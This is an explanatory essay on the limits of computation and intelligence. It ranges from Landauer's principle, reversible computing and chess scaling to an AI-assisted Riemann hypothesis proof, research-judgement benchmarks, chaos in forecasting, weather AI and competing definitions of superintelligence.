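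Heat is at least as serious a problem as delay. A ball's volume grows faster than its surface, so a bigger computer has less surface for cooling each part. If a ball produces *P* watts per cubic metre and must stay below 1,000 kelvin, its radius can be at most 170/*P* kilometres when it cools only by radiating from its surface. At the brain's rate of about 15,000 watts per cubic metre, that is 11 metres. Pipes and radiators would help, but Zeus, which Sandberg keeps at 4 kelvin, can shed only ten billion watts. That allows 2.6 × 10³² bit erasures a second. If Zeus does 10⁴⁹ operations a second, it can erase a bit in only one of every 40 million billion operations.

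### Computing without erasing

Zeus can work only because Landauer's minimum applies to erasing information rather than to computing itself. Changing every 0 to a 1 and every 1 to a 0 loses no information, because the old value can be worked out from the new one. The AND operation loses information because it gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so three different pairs of inputs give 0.

A *reversible* computer avoids such losses by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. Adding 3 and 4 to get 7 is reversible if the machine keeps the 3. A reversible version of AND takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the answer, and the first two still hold the inputs.

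A computer that never erases anything fills its memory with old inputs and intermediate results. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to clear them without erasing any information. The machine runs the calculation, copies the answer to a blank area and runs the calculation backwards, which restores everything else to its starting state. According to Sandberg, any computation can be made reversible in this way with a modest increase in time and memory.

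In principle, a reversible computer could do any amount of computation on almost no energy. In practice, it would have to erase some bits, which uses energy. Correcting an error is irreversible because several wrong states have to lead to the same right one. Storing new information once the memory is full also means erasing old information. Reversible machines also have to run slowly to use so little energy, so a mind thinking as fast as possible would still produce heat.

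### Thinking forever

If erasing information takes less energy as the temperature falls, a mind that could wait for the universe to cool might never have to stop thinking. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, argued that life and communication could continue forever on a finite store of energy if living things could slow down as their surroundings cooled.

The physicist Freeman Dyson assumed that the speed of thought and the energy needed for each thought are both proportional to temperature, so the power a mind uses is proportional to the square of the temperature. Suppose the temperature drops to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its initial value in successive ages of equal length. The total number of thoughts is then proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit, while the total energy is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which stays below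 1.65. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* gives the general condition for unlimited thought on finite energy: the temperature must be inversely proportional to time raised to a power greater than a half and at most one.

Waste heat complicates this plan. A radiator's maximum output falls with the cube of the temperature, faster than the heat the mind produces, so below some temperature the mind could no longer cool itself. Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate for longer and longer periods while its radiators kept working. By Dyson's figures, a society as complex as present-day humanity could live this way forever on less energy than the Sun gives off in a day.

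The cosmologists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied in 2000 with *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, which started from the discovery that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If a constant energy of empty space causes this, space will always contain a faint background radiation at about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and nothing can get colder without a refrigerator that uses energy. One joule would then be enough for more than 10⁵² erasures, but not for an unlimited number. The expansion would also carry distant galaxies and their energy out of reach.

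Some of their objections would apply even without the acceleration. Something has to wake the sleeping mind, and an alarm clock uses energy and eventually breaks, with nobody awake to repair it. Reversible thinking does not make the plan work either, because a mind made of a finite amount of matter has a finite number of states and would eventually have to erase something or repeat itself. Krauss and Starkman do not count endless reshuffling of the same data as life.

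*The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson's later writing for the point that his plan fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. The acceleration also counts against a rival proposal from the physicist Frank Tipler, in which the universe collapses and a mind uses the energy of the collapse to think infinitely many thoughts before the end.

As far as anyone knows, no mind in our universe can have unbounded memory or think forever. Krauss and Starkman regard this as more a philosophical limit than a practical one, since the energy available could support creatures like us for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

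### How far above us is the ceiling?

The computer scientist Toby Walsh is not convinced that these figures settle whether there is room for minds much better than ours. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially. He accepts that physical limits on electronic machines are probably much higher than those on brains. But complex systems also have limits that are not written into physical laws. His example is Dunbar's number, the 100 to 250 stable relationships that a person can keep up. Intelligence may have a similar limit, and Walsh sees little reason to assume that it is far above us, or that we are close to it.

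Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that the limits may be so distant that we would never notice them. Yampolskiy had earlier listed many of the same physical limits, including Lloyd's, so the dispute is mainly about how soon they would matter. Yampolskiy also suggests that the constants of physics might change over time, but nobody has good evidence of a change large enough to help.

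They disagree in the same way about diminishing returns. Walsh points out that if each generation of machines improves by half as much as the one before, the total never more than doubles. Yampolskiy answers with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, whose steps also shrink but whose total grows forever. The mathematics is right, but the series grows too slowly to suggest rapid progress. It takes 12,367 steps to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20.

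Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that machines could get close to the physical limits wherever brains fall short of them. Their 10,000-fold estimate of thinking speed was deliberately cautious, and they think physics may permit minds millions or billions of times faster than people. They also expect these minds to think better.

Yudkowsky and Soares are clearly right about hardware. Brains use far more energy than the minimum, their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and even Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would do 10²⁵ times as many operations per second as a brain. Walsh's point still holds, because a count of operations does not show how much intelligence they produce. But Dunbar's number is a weak example. Robin Dunbar derived it from a pattern across primates, in which species with a larger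 neocortex relative to the rest of the brain live in larger groups, so the limit seems to rise with hardware. To support a ceiling just above human intelligence, Walsh would need an example of a mental ability that stops improving however much computing power is added, on a task where better answers exist.

### Limits that would bind sooner

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's Rubin chip, introduced in the second half of 2026, does about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on four-bit numbers and uses roughly 2,000 watts. That is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, or 20 million times the minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature.

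This comparison overstates the room for improvement, because one operation erases more than one bit. A four-bit multiplication takes on the order of a hundred logic gates, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 200,000. A switch must also use enough energy to avoid flipping by accident. The chance that heat knocks a bit over a barrier of height *E* is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), so an error rate of one in 10¹⁷ needs a barrier of about 39*kT*, or 56 times Landauer's minimum. If the chip dissipates that energy at every step, as ordinary chips do, the gap shrinks to a factor of a few thousand. Going further would require recovering the energy, as reversible computers do.

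Walsh cites Koomey's law, the observation that computations per joule have doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. At that pace, a 200,000-fold improvement would take 28 years. Progress has slowed since about 2000, so it would probably take longer.

At Carlsmith's middle estimate, the brain does 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about three times as many as Rubin, although Rubin's operations are at very low precision. Chips could overtake the brain on this measure long before they approach a physical limit.

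Electricity is a more immediate constraint. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, calls power "the ultimate constraint" on AI data centres. A 500-megawatt site could run perhaps 150,000 Rubin chips with their supporting equipment. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Nvidia reports that its Rubin systems process up to 30 times as much text per megawatt as the previous generation when running AI agents. Agents need this efficiency because they use about 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat, according to Mitchell (2026) in *NVIDIA says Vera Rubin boosts AI throughput per megawatt*. The 30-fold figure is the manufacturer's best case rather than a typical gain, and most of it probably comes from moving data more efficiently, since the chips' arithmetic per watt has improved much less.

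Few of the limits listed in Ord's August 2026 paper on intelligence explosions are laws of nature. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. Any civilisation near the Sun has the energy of only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and reaching the others would take a very long time. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far below what that chip could support. Training data lack much of what people know but never write down, such as how bread dough should feel when it is ready. The first AI in an intelligence explosion might also have flaws that stop the process early.

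If Ord is right, two intelligence explosions could end at very different levels, depending on where they started and which limit they reached. Replacing silicon or neural networks might raise a limit, but a system stuck below it would have to be intelligent enough to invent the replacement.

Other limits affect the pace of improvement rather than its end point. Each round of improvement takes time, and Ord doubts that this time can shrink to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. A system that got ten per cent better in every round would improve about threefold a year with monthly rounds and about 140-fold with weekly ones. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, growth would continue at a steady exponential rate until the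 system approached the lowest ceiling.

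## What extra computation buys in games, mathematics and the physical world

The laws of physics allow machines that compute far more than any brain, but a count of operations does not show what the extra computing would achieve. Better evidence comes from particular tasks, where people can compare machines' gains in skill with their gains in computing power. Board games are the easiest place to start because players already have an exact scale of skill.

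### Doubling the computer at chess

Chess organisations rate players in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent against them, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91 per cent.

Around 2016 Andreas Strangmüller, who tests chess programs, matched the program Komodo against itself and gave one side twice as long to think, which has the same effect as a computer twice as fast. Going from 10 to 20 seconds a game added 144 rating points. Each further doubling added less than the one before, and the eighth, from about 21 to 43 minutes, added only 51. Altogether, 256 times as much thinking time added 766 points.

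The gains shrink partly because no one can play better than perfectly. Two very strong programs draw most of their games, and in a drawn position there may be no better move. Draughts has already reached this limit. Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved in 2007 that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so a program that already plays without mistakes gains nothing from a faster computer.

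In 2021 Andy Jones trained hundreds of programs to play the board game Hex on boards from three cells wide to nine. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 points to a program's Elo rating, so a program with twice the computation of its opponent won roughly two games in three. The gains stayed steady until the program played perfectly. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven.

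*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) uses the shrinking gains from extra search in chess to argue that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. It describes an experiment with the chess engine Stockfish on 100 middlegame positions. For each one, a search of 2³⁴ positions, which took about four hours, identified the three best moves. Searching 2³⁰ positions was no more likely to find one of those moves than searching 2²³, which is 128 times fewer.

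This conclusion doesn't follow, because the experiment counted how often the moves differed, not how much worse they were. The curve also flattens far above the human level. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, running on a mobile phone and examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Michael Hippke later slowed down a 2016 version of Stockfish and estimated that it would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer.

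The history of Go is similar. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, using four of Google's AI chips against the older program's 48. In both games, better methods contributed at least as much as better hardware, and returns diminished only after programs had surpassed every human player.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Open problems in mathematics have no equivalent of the Elo scale, and we cannot tell from the outside whether a machine will solve a given problem next month or only after a century.

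In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a related new result along the way. According to Anthropic's record of one session, a conversation between one person and a coordinating copy of Claude lasted 54 hours over three days. The coordinator did almost no mathematics itself and instead wrote briefs for other copies. Each brief set a target, listed earlier reports to read and required a control case, a function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. Any argument that worked equally well for that function had to contain a mistake.

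Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved". Alpöge and Claude had a proof by mid-November. According to thezvi, Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a result that OpenAI announced and ends on 16 November with a more general version of the hypothesis.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge chose the direction, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about a simpler system that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end.

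He published a four-page note on 20 November, and the proof itself as 17 million lines of Lean code. He kept back a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages because he considered it unreadable. Even at two minutes a page, which is much too fast to follow a proof, reading it would take about four years of full-time work.

Lean can check the steps of a proof, but people had to check that the statement being proved was really the Riemann hypothesis. Within a day, the volunteers and organisations that maintain Lean and its library of proved mathematics, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. They also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof,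 in case the original files contained malicious code.

People have verified the proof much more thoroughly than they have understood it. Alpöge, though enthusiastic about its key step, admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who called this moment historic but said there was "much work to be done" to understand the details.

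Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how much computation the proof took. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not name the version of Claude. Comparing August with November doesn't isolate the effect of computing power, because a new idea from OpenAI's work arrived in between. The episode does show how suddenly ability can appear. Thirty-five days before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that a proof might come in 2050. Professional forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Millennium problems by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

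A proof checker such as Lean makes extra computation unusually valuable. If each independent attempt at a step of a proof has a one in a thousand chance of success, a machine that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and with 5,000 attempts the chance is over 99 per cent. Lean can then pick out the attempt that worked. Without a checker, the machine would have thousands of plausible arguments and no reliable way to choose among them.

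### When nobody can check the answer

*Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis doesn't carry over far beyond mathematics and programming. AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding. There is some evidence of such a gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

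Choosing which research to do is a good test of judgement, since it may take months to find out whether a choice was right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs on which they felt strongly. Even so, they estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the final labels only 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60 per cent of the time.

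Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, although that autumn's models were much better at mathematics than their predecessors.

With only 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would usually get between 40 and 60 per cent right, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance, and a score below half may just be bad luck. The test also measures agreement with researchers rather than whether a project worked, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them. A commenter on the forum copy of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

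Another test, *IdeaTaste* (2026), compares the research ideas that AI agents propose with the papers people went on to write. Experts who did not know which ideas came from AI judged the agents' unmatched ideas less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers the agents had failed to anticipate. This makes it harder to explain the mismatches entirely by different tastes or by agents finding good ideas that people missed.

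Weak judgement wastes computation. Suppose a model generates eight proposals, one of them clearly the best, and compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament. The best proposal wins only if the judge gets three comparisons right in a row. A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time picks it about 22 per cent of the time, and one who is right 77 per cent of the time picks it about 46 per cent of the time. With 1,024 proposals there are ten rounds, and the chances fall to 0.6 and 7 per cent, whereas a perfect checker would still find the best one every time.

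The real figures would be better, because some proposals are obviously bad and a judge can compare the others more than once. But repeated comparisons don't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time. A superintelligence would need better judgement as well as more ideas, and the TASTE results suggest that the two don't necessarily improve together.

### Why small errors grow

In the physical world, a mind has to measure things as well as think about them, and its measurements are never exact. In many systems, these errors hardly matter. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead without knowing the Moon's position exactly. In a *chaotic* system, however, small errors grow exponentially until they are as large as the system's normal variation.

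If the error at the start is δ, after a time *t* it is roughly δ × e^(λ*t*). The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some tolerance Δ, which happens after

*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Prediction is so hard because the length of a forecast grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. Measuring a million times more precisely makes the initial error δ a million times smaller, but the natural logarithm of a million is only about 13.8, so the forecast lasts about 14 units of 1/λ longer, however good it was before. If errors multiply by *e*, about 2.7, every day, that adds about two weeks.

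*Limits of the Technological Singularity* tests this on a very simple system that squares a number and subtracts 1.9 every second. Starting from 0.5, the results are −1.65, then 0.8225, then about −1.22, and they keep jumping around between −2 and 2. If the number is a position in metres and the first measurement is wrong by the width of an atom, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. With a million times more accuracy, it fails after 74 seconds. The extra 25 seconds imply a λ of about 0.55 per second, so the error doubles roughly every second and a quarter. Even a measurement accurate to the Planck length would extend the forecast to only about 154 seconds. That length is about 10⁻³⁵ metres, and physicists doubt that measuring any shorter distance makes sense.

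*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (AI Impacts, 2023) applies the same reasoning to AI, using pinball as an example. On a simplified table with three round bumpers, each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by about five. Someone who knows the position to the nearest millimetre loses track of the ball after about two bounces, when the error has grown to 2.5 centimetres, while someone who knows it to the width of an atom loses track after 12. Quantum mechanics blurs the position of an 80-gram ball by at least about 10⁻¹⁷ metres between bounces, so no intelligence could predict much beyond 22 bounces.

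Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that no program can always calculate how far ahead it can predict, for reasons related to the halting problem. Ganguly only sketches the proof, and it concerns a method that would work for every environment. In practice, weather forecasters find how far ahead they can predict by checking old forecasts against what happened.

### Three arguments for a ceiling

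Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks simulation takes too much computation for a superhuman engineer to be possible. "The only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe," he said on a podcast in 2024. Shapira, in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, summarises his view as the claim that pieces of the world are so hard to simulate that the computation needed would put superintelligence out of reach. If Casado is right, predicting what a new drug does in the body would take a computer about as complicated as the body.

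His premise is true of some systems, and it resembles Wolfram's idea that certain processes have no shortcut. But engineers seldom need an exact simulation. A bridge designer doesn't track the atoms in the steel, because a few measurements, such as its strength and stiffness, are enough. Shapira prefers to think of intelligence as the ability to hit small, valuable targets in an enormous space of possibilities. A machine can do this without predicting everything, if it can recognise some designs that will work.

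The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022) that extra thinking power should help most with short-term tasks. The further ahead anyone looks, the more uncertain the future becomes, and the less a complicated model improves on a simple one. A supercomputer, for example, predicts next month's weather little better than the average for the time of year does. Barak and Edelman conclude that people who use AI tools for short-term tasks, and set the long-term goals themselves, could compete successfully with an AI that pursues long-term goals of its own.

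The first half of this argument is strong, and the formula for prediction time supports it. The second half holds only if people can keep up. A company that replans every week doesn't need to forecast a year ahead, but it must replan as fast as its rival. If the rival makes a thousand sound short-term decisions in the time a human manager takes to read a summary of one, the manager's long-term judgment may not help much.

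Experiments are the other obstacle. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher with a pool of ideas, a fraction *r* of which would lead to progress. With probability β, the researcher picks the best idea available, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance that the next test succeeds is then

β + (1 − β) × *r*

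and β serves as the measure of intelligence. A perfect picker has a β of 1 and always succeeds. If one idea in a hundred is good, a researcher with a β of 0.1 succeeds 10.9 per cent of the time and needs about nine tests for each success. If every test takes three months, the perfect picker makes an advance every three months and the other researcher every 28 months. The perfect picker can never be more than ten times as fast, because as good ideas get rarer the ratio approaches 1 divided by 0.1.

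Luuk also ran simulations in which a discovery could depend on earlier ones. With a β of 1, the agent took 9.4 units of time to discover everything when tests were quick, as they are in software, and 902 when each test took 100 times as long. Requiring permission for some steps slowed the cleverest agents most, because they otherwise spent the least time waiting. In the software simulation, an agent with a β of 0.9 was 8.6 times as fast as one with a β of 0.1, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps needed permission. Similarly, under Amdahl's law, any part of a project that cannot be sped up limits how much faster the whole project can go.

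### Fewer tests, and more control

Luuk's limit depends on the assumption that intelligence affects only the order in which a researcher tests ideas. A clever researcher can also design better tests. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples is contaminated and the test takes a day. Testing one sample after another could take nearly three years. A researcher can instead number the samples in binary, using ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures. A drop of each sample goes into the first mixture if its first digit is 1, into the second if its second digit is 1, and so on. The next day, the ten results give the contaminated sample's number in binary.

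Even this researcher has to wait a day, because no design can remove the time one test takes. A drug trial that has to show whether patients live five years longer will take five years, unless somebody finds an earlier sign that predicts the result. Better models can still replace some tests, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein shapes that laboratories would otherwise have measured. Luuk accepts that purely digital work faces a much weaker limit, which matters a lot because AI research is largely digital.

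Chaos is also less of an obstacle to someone who can intervene. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still and shoot it from a position they know, so they don't have to predict a dozen bounces. In the squaring example, the forecast fails within a minute if no one intervenes. But someone who could measure the number to the width of an atom and nudge it back onto the expected path every 20 seconds would keep the error below about a hundredth of a millimetre indefinitely.

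Sensitivity to small changes can even be useful. In the early 1980s NASA sent an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet using small engine burns and repeated passes near the Moon. It had too little fuel to get there with its engines alone, but near certain points in space a tiny push greatly changes where a spacecraft goes.

Driverless cars also rely on frequent correction. A car can't predict what a pedestrian will do in 30 seconds, so it keeps looking and leaves room to brake. Casado used these cars as an example of slow progress, saying in 2024 that after 20 years and nearly $100 billion they still cost three times as much to run as Uber. By November 2026, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. In its own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes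 than among comparable human drivers. Waymo trains and tests its software in virtual versions of the cities it serves, but its cars drive without an exact forecast of everything around them.

Controlling a system requires measuring it often, acting quickly and having a strong enough means of changing its course. Nobody can do this with a hurricane, and a government may find it hard with an economy.

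These limits also apply to a machine's rivals. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* concedes that a small advantage can be decisive: a trader who can predict share prices five seconds further ahead than anyone else can dominate the market, and an employer will prefer an accountant who finds 3 per cent more in tax savings. So its estimate that machines will be only slightly better than people would not be very reassuring even if it were correct.

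### The weather as a test

Weather forecasting is a fair test of most of these arguments because it involves chaos, computationally demanding simulation and limited data. For decades, forecasts of a given accuracy reached about one day further ahead each decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was about as good as a five-day forecast in 2005. Over the same period, the fastest supercomputers became more than a hundred times faster, or about seven doublings of computing power. Part of the extra day came from better satellites and methods.

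Conventional weather forecasts simulate the atmosphere by dividing it into millions of boxes and applying the laws of physics to each. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network trained on 39 years of past weather. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while the conventional method took hours on a supercomputer. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. In February 2025 the European centre began running its own AI model alongside its conventional one, and estimated that the AI model used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

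This counts against Casado's argument, at least in its strong form. The atmosphere is a standard example of something hard to simulate, and a system that skips most of the simulation now predicts it better than detailed simulation does. The network learned regularities in the records that make much of the detailed calculation unnecessary.

The argument from missing data is stronger. GraphCast learned from decades of satellite, balloon and weather station records, which physical models had helped to fill in. It also needs a conventional system to supply the current state of the atmosphere before each forecast. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all the strong tropical cyclones from the training data of another AI model, FourCastNet. The model then failed to predict the strongest storms, forecasting weaker ones instead. It did better when the training data included similar storms from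 a different ocean.

Barak and Edelman's claim also holds up fairly well in weather forecasting. AI models have the clearest advantage in forecasts a few days ahead, and after about two weeks every method drifts towards the seasonal average. In June 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its cyclone model predicted a storm's path five days ahead about as accurately as the European centre's model did three and a half days ahead. The extra day and a half of warning can decide whether a city has time to evacuate.

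The two-week limit may be less certain than it looks, because the formula for prediction time has no fixed ceiling and a better measurement always adds some time. But small errors in the atmosphere grow much faster than large ones, so each improvement in measurement adds less time than the last. An error in a single thundercloud can double within an hour or so, while one in a whole weather system takes days. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that reducing today's errors tenfold would add as much as five days to forecasts, but that almost no improvement would extend detailed forecasts past about two weeks.

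In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used GraphCast to challenge this estimate. They adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 until the results matched the weather that followed, and found that some skill then lasted for more than 30 days. Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, because the adjustments relied on knowing what happened next. Tobias Selz and George Craig had also found in 2023 that another AI weather model, Pangu-Weather, did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. Month-long forecasts may therefore be possible only in a simulated atmosphere where such errors grow more slowly than in the real one.

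## How superintelligence should be defined

In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the new term keeps the old one's legal meaning, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set. That definition includes spam filters. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, so the meaning may change.

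Trump's officials say the new name better conveys what today's systems can do. That may be a fair reason to rename a technology, but a term that covers every AI system cannot distinguish those that far exceed people. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". He did not say where the bar is. Definitions set it by comparing a system with individual people, large organisations or a mathematical ideal, or by the speed and memory of its hardware.

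### Better than any person

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would have to beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best novelist at writing novels, not just be cleverer overall than each person. Bostrom's 1998 definition, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", is nearly as demanding but allows a few exceptions. His 2014 definition compares the machine with "humans" but doesn't specify whether they are the best or typical.

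In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The first signatories, listed by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, ranged from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to the broadcaster Steve Bannon. The organisers describe superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everybody working together. The second reading would set a standard that no government could meet, so the ban would cover far fewer systems.

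Executives at AI companies use similar wording. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman places superintelligence far beyond an AI that matches human performance at all tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets a lower bar in *The Adolescence of Technology* for what he calls "powerful AI", which must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

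The best argument for comparing machines with individuals is that anyone can check the result. A machine can play the world chess champion, sit the same exam as a student or submit a story to judges who do not know who wrote it. However, most of what people achieve takes more than one person. Nobody can design and build a jet engine alone, so a machine that outperformed each individual engineer might still do worse than the company that employs them.

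### Better than a large organisation

In DeepMind's report, Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" for a system that "exceeds the performance of large human-expert collectives on virtually all tasks". They judge a collective by the best result that a well-coordinated group from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its most gifted member or a team of the ideal size. Such a system would therefore also outperform every individual.

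They also give a minimum standard. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010, and it should need a tenth of the time or less. The date matters because people keep acquiring better tools, and without a cutoff the experts could match any superintelligence by inventing one and asking it for the answer.

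This definition suits machines that can copy themselves. A single AI system might consist of millions of copies, so comparing it with one person would be odd. The definition also lets Genewein and colleagues avoid deciding whether the copies are one mind or many. The standard is high, but some human projects have been larger. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, though most were not experts, and took eight years to reach the Moon.

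Genewein and colleagues considered an even higher bar, under which a system would be superintelligent only if help from a large group of people did not improve its performance. They rejected this partly because readers might conclude that such a system would make people obsolete, though people would still have to decide what was worth asking it to do. They also concede that a system that only matched human experts at everything would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

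The definition's main weakness is that nobody can run the comparison. No one can assemble 20,000 experts who have forgotten everything since 2010, and real organisations are never as well coordinated as the imaginary one. Genewein and colleagues consider building a practical benchmark for general superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem, because at some point there are no human answers to compare with. They suggest contests between machines, or measuring progress towards open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, though the results would be slow to arrive and noisy.

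### Closer to an ideal

The Legg-Hutter score compares agents with AIXI, the ideal reasoner that gets the highest possible score, rather than with people. Nobody has proposed a score at which superintelligence begins. Genewein and colleagues require only a "significant difference" between the scores of a human-level system and a superintelligent one.

This approach is attractive because its scale stays the same when people get better tools, and it includes tasks that no person has attempted. It also makes clear what it means for one superintelligence to be far more intelligent than another, as could happen. But someone would still have to measure people on the same scale to find out which scores were superhuman, and no one can calculate anyone's score exactly.

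A high score might also have little to do with the tasks people care about. The score favours simple environments, so a 1,000-bit environment gets 2⁹⁹⁰ times less weight than a 10-bit one. A hospital would surely take more than 1,000 bits to describe, so an agent's skill at running a particular hospital would barely affect its score. Genewein and colleagues mention restricting the score to tasks of human interest. That would fix the problem, but it would sacrifice many of AIXI's mathematical guarantees and make the definition depend on people again.

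### More speed or memory

Bostrom's definition of a speed superintelligence still refers to human ability, whereas a pure resource definition would specify only a number of operations per second or bits of memory.

A computation threshold is useful because an official can check it before anyone runs the system. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. But a threshold like this would be a poor definition of superintelligence because it measures how much computation a system uses rather than what the system can do, so a huge data centre running a trivial program would meet it.

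The right number would also keep changing. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in five years.

### Six hard cases

These definitions disagree about some unusual cases. The table shows which cases count as superintelligence under each definition. A group is treated as one system wherever the definition allows it.

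| Case | Better than any person | Better than a large organisation | Far above people on the Legg-Hutter score | Far more speed or memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical human mind, a million times faster | Probably, after enough study | Perhaps, if the work is mostly thinking | Only if extra thought improves its choices | Yes |
| A million copies of a typical person | Doubtful | Perhaps, if the work divides well | Perhaps | Yes, in total |
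| An unlimited table of excellent answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A system that answers anything, after a century | No | No | Yes | Not in speed |
| A prover of famous theorems with poor research judgement | No | No | Possibly | Probably |
| People with strong AI | Yes, if they count as one system | Possibly, against the experts of 2010 | At least as high as the AI alone | Yes |

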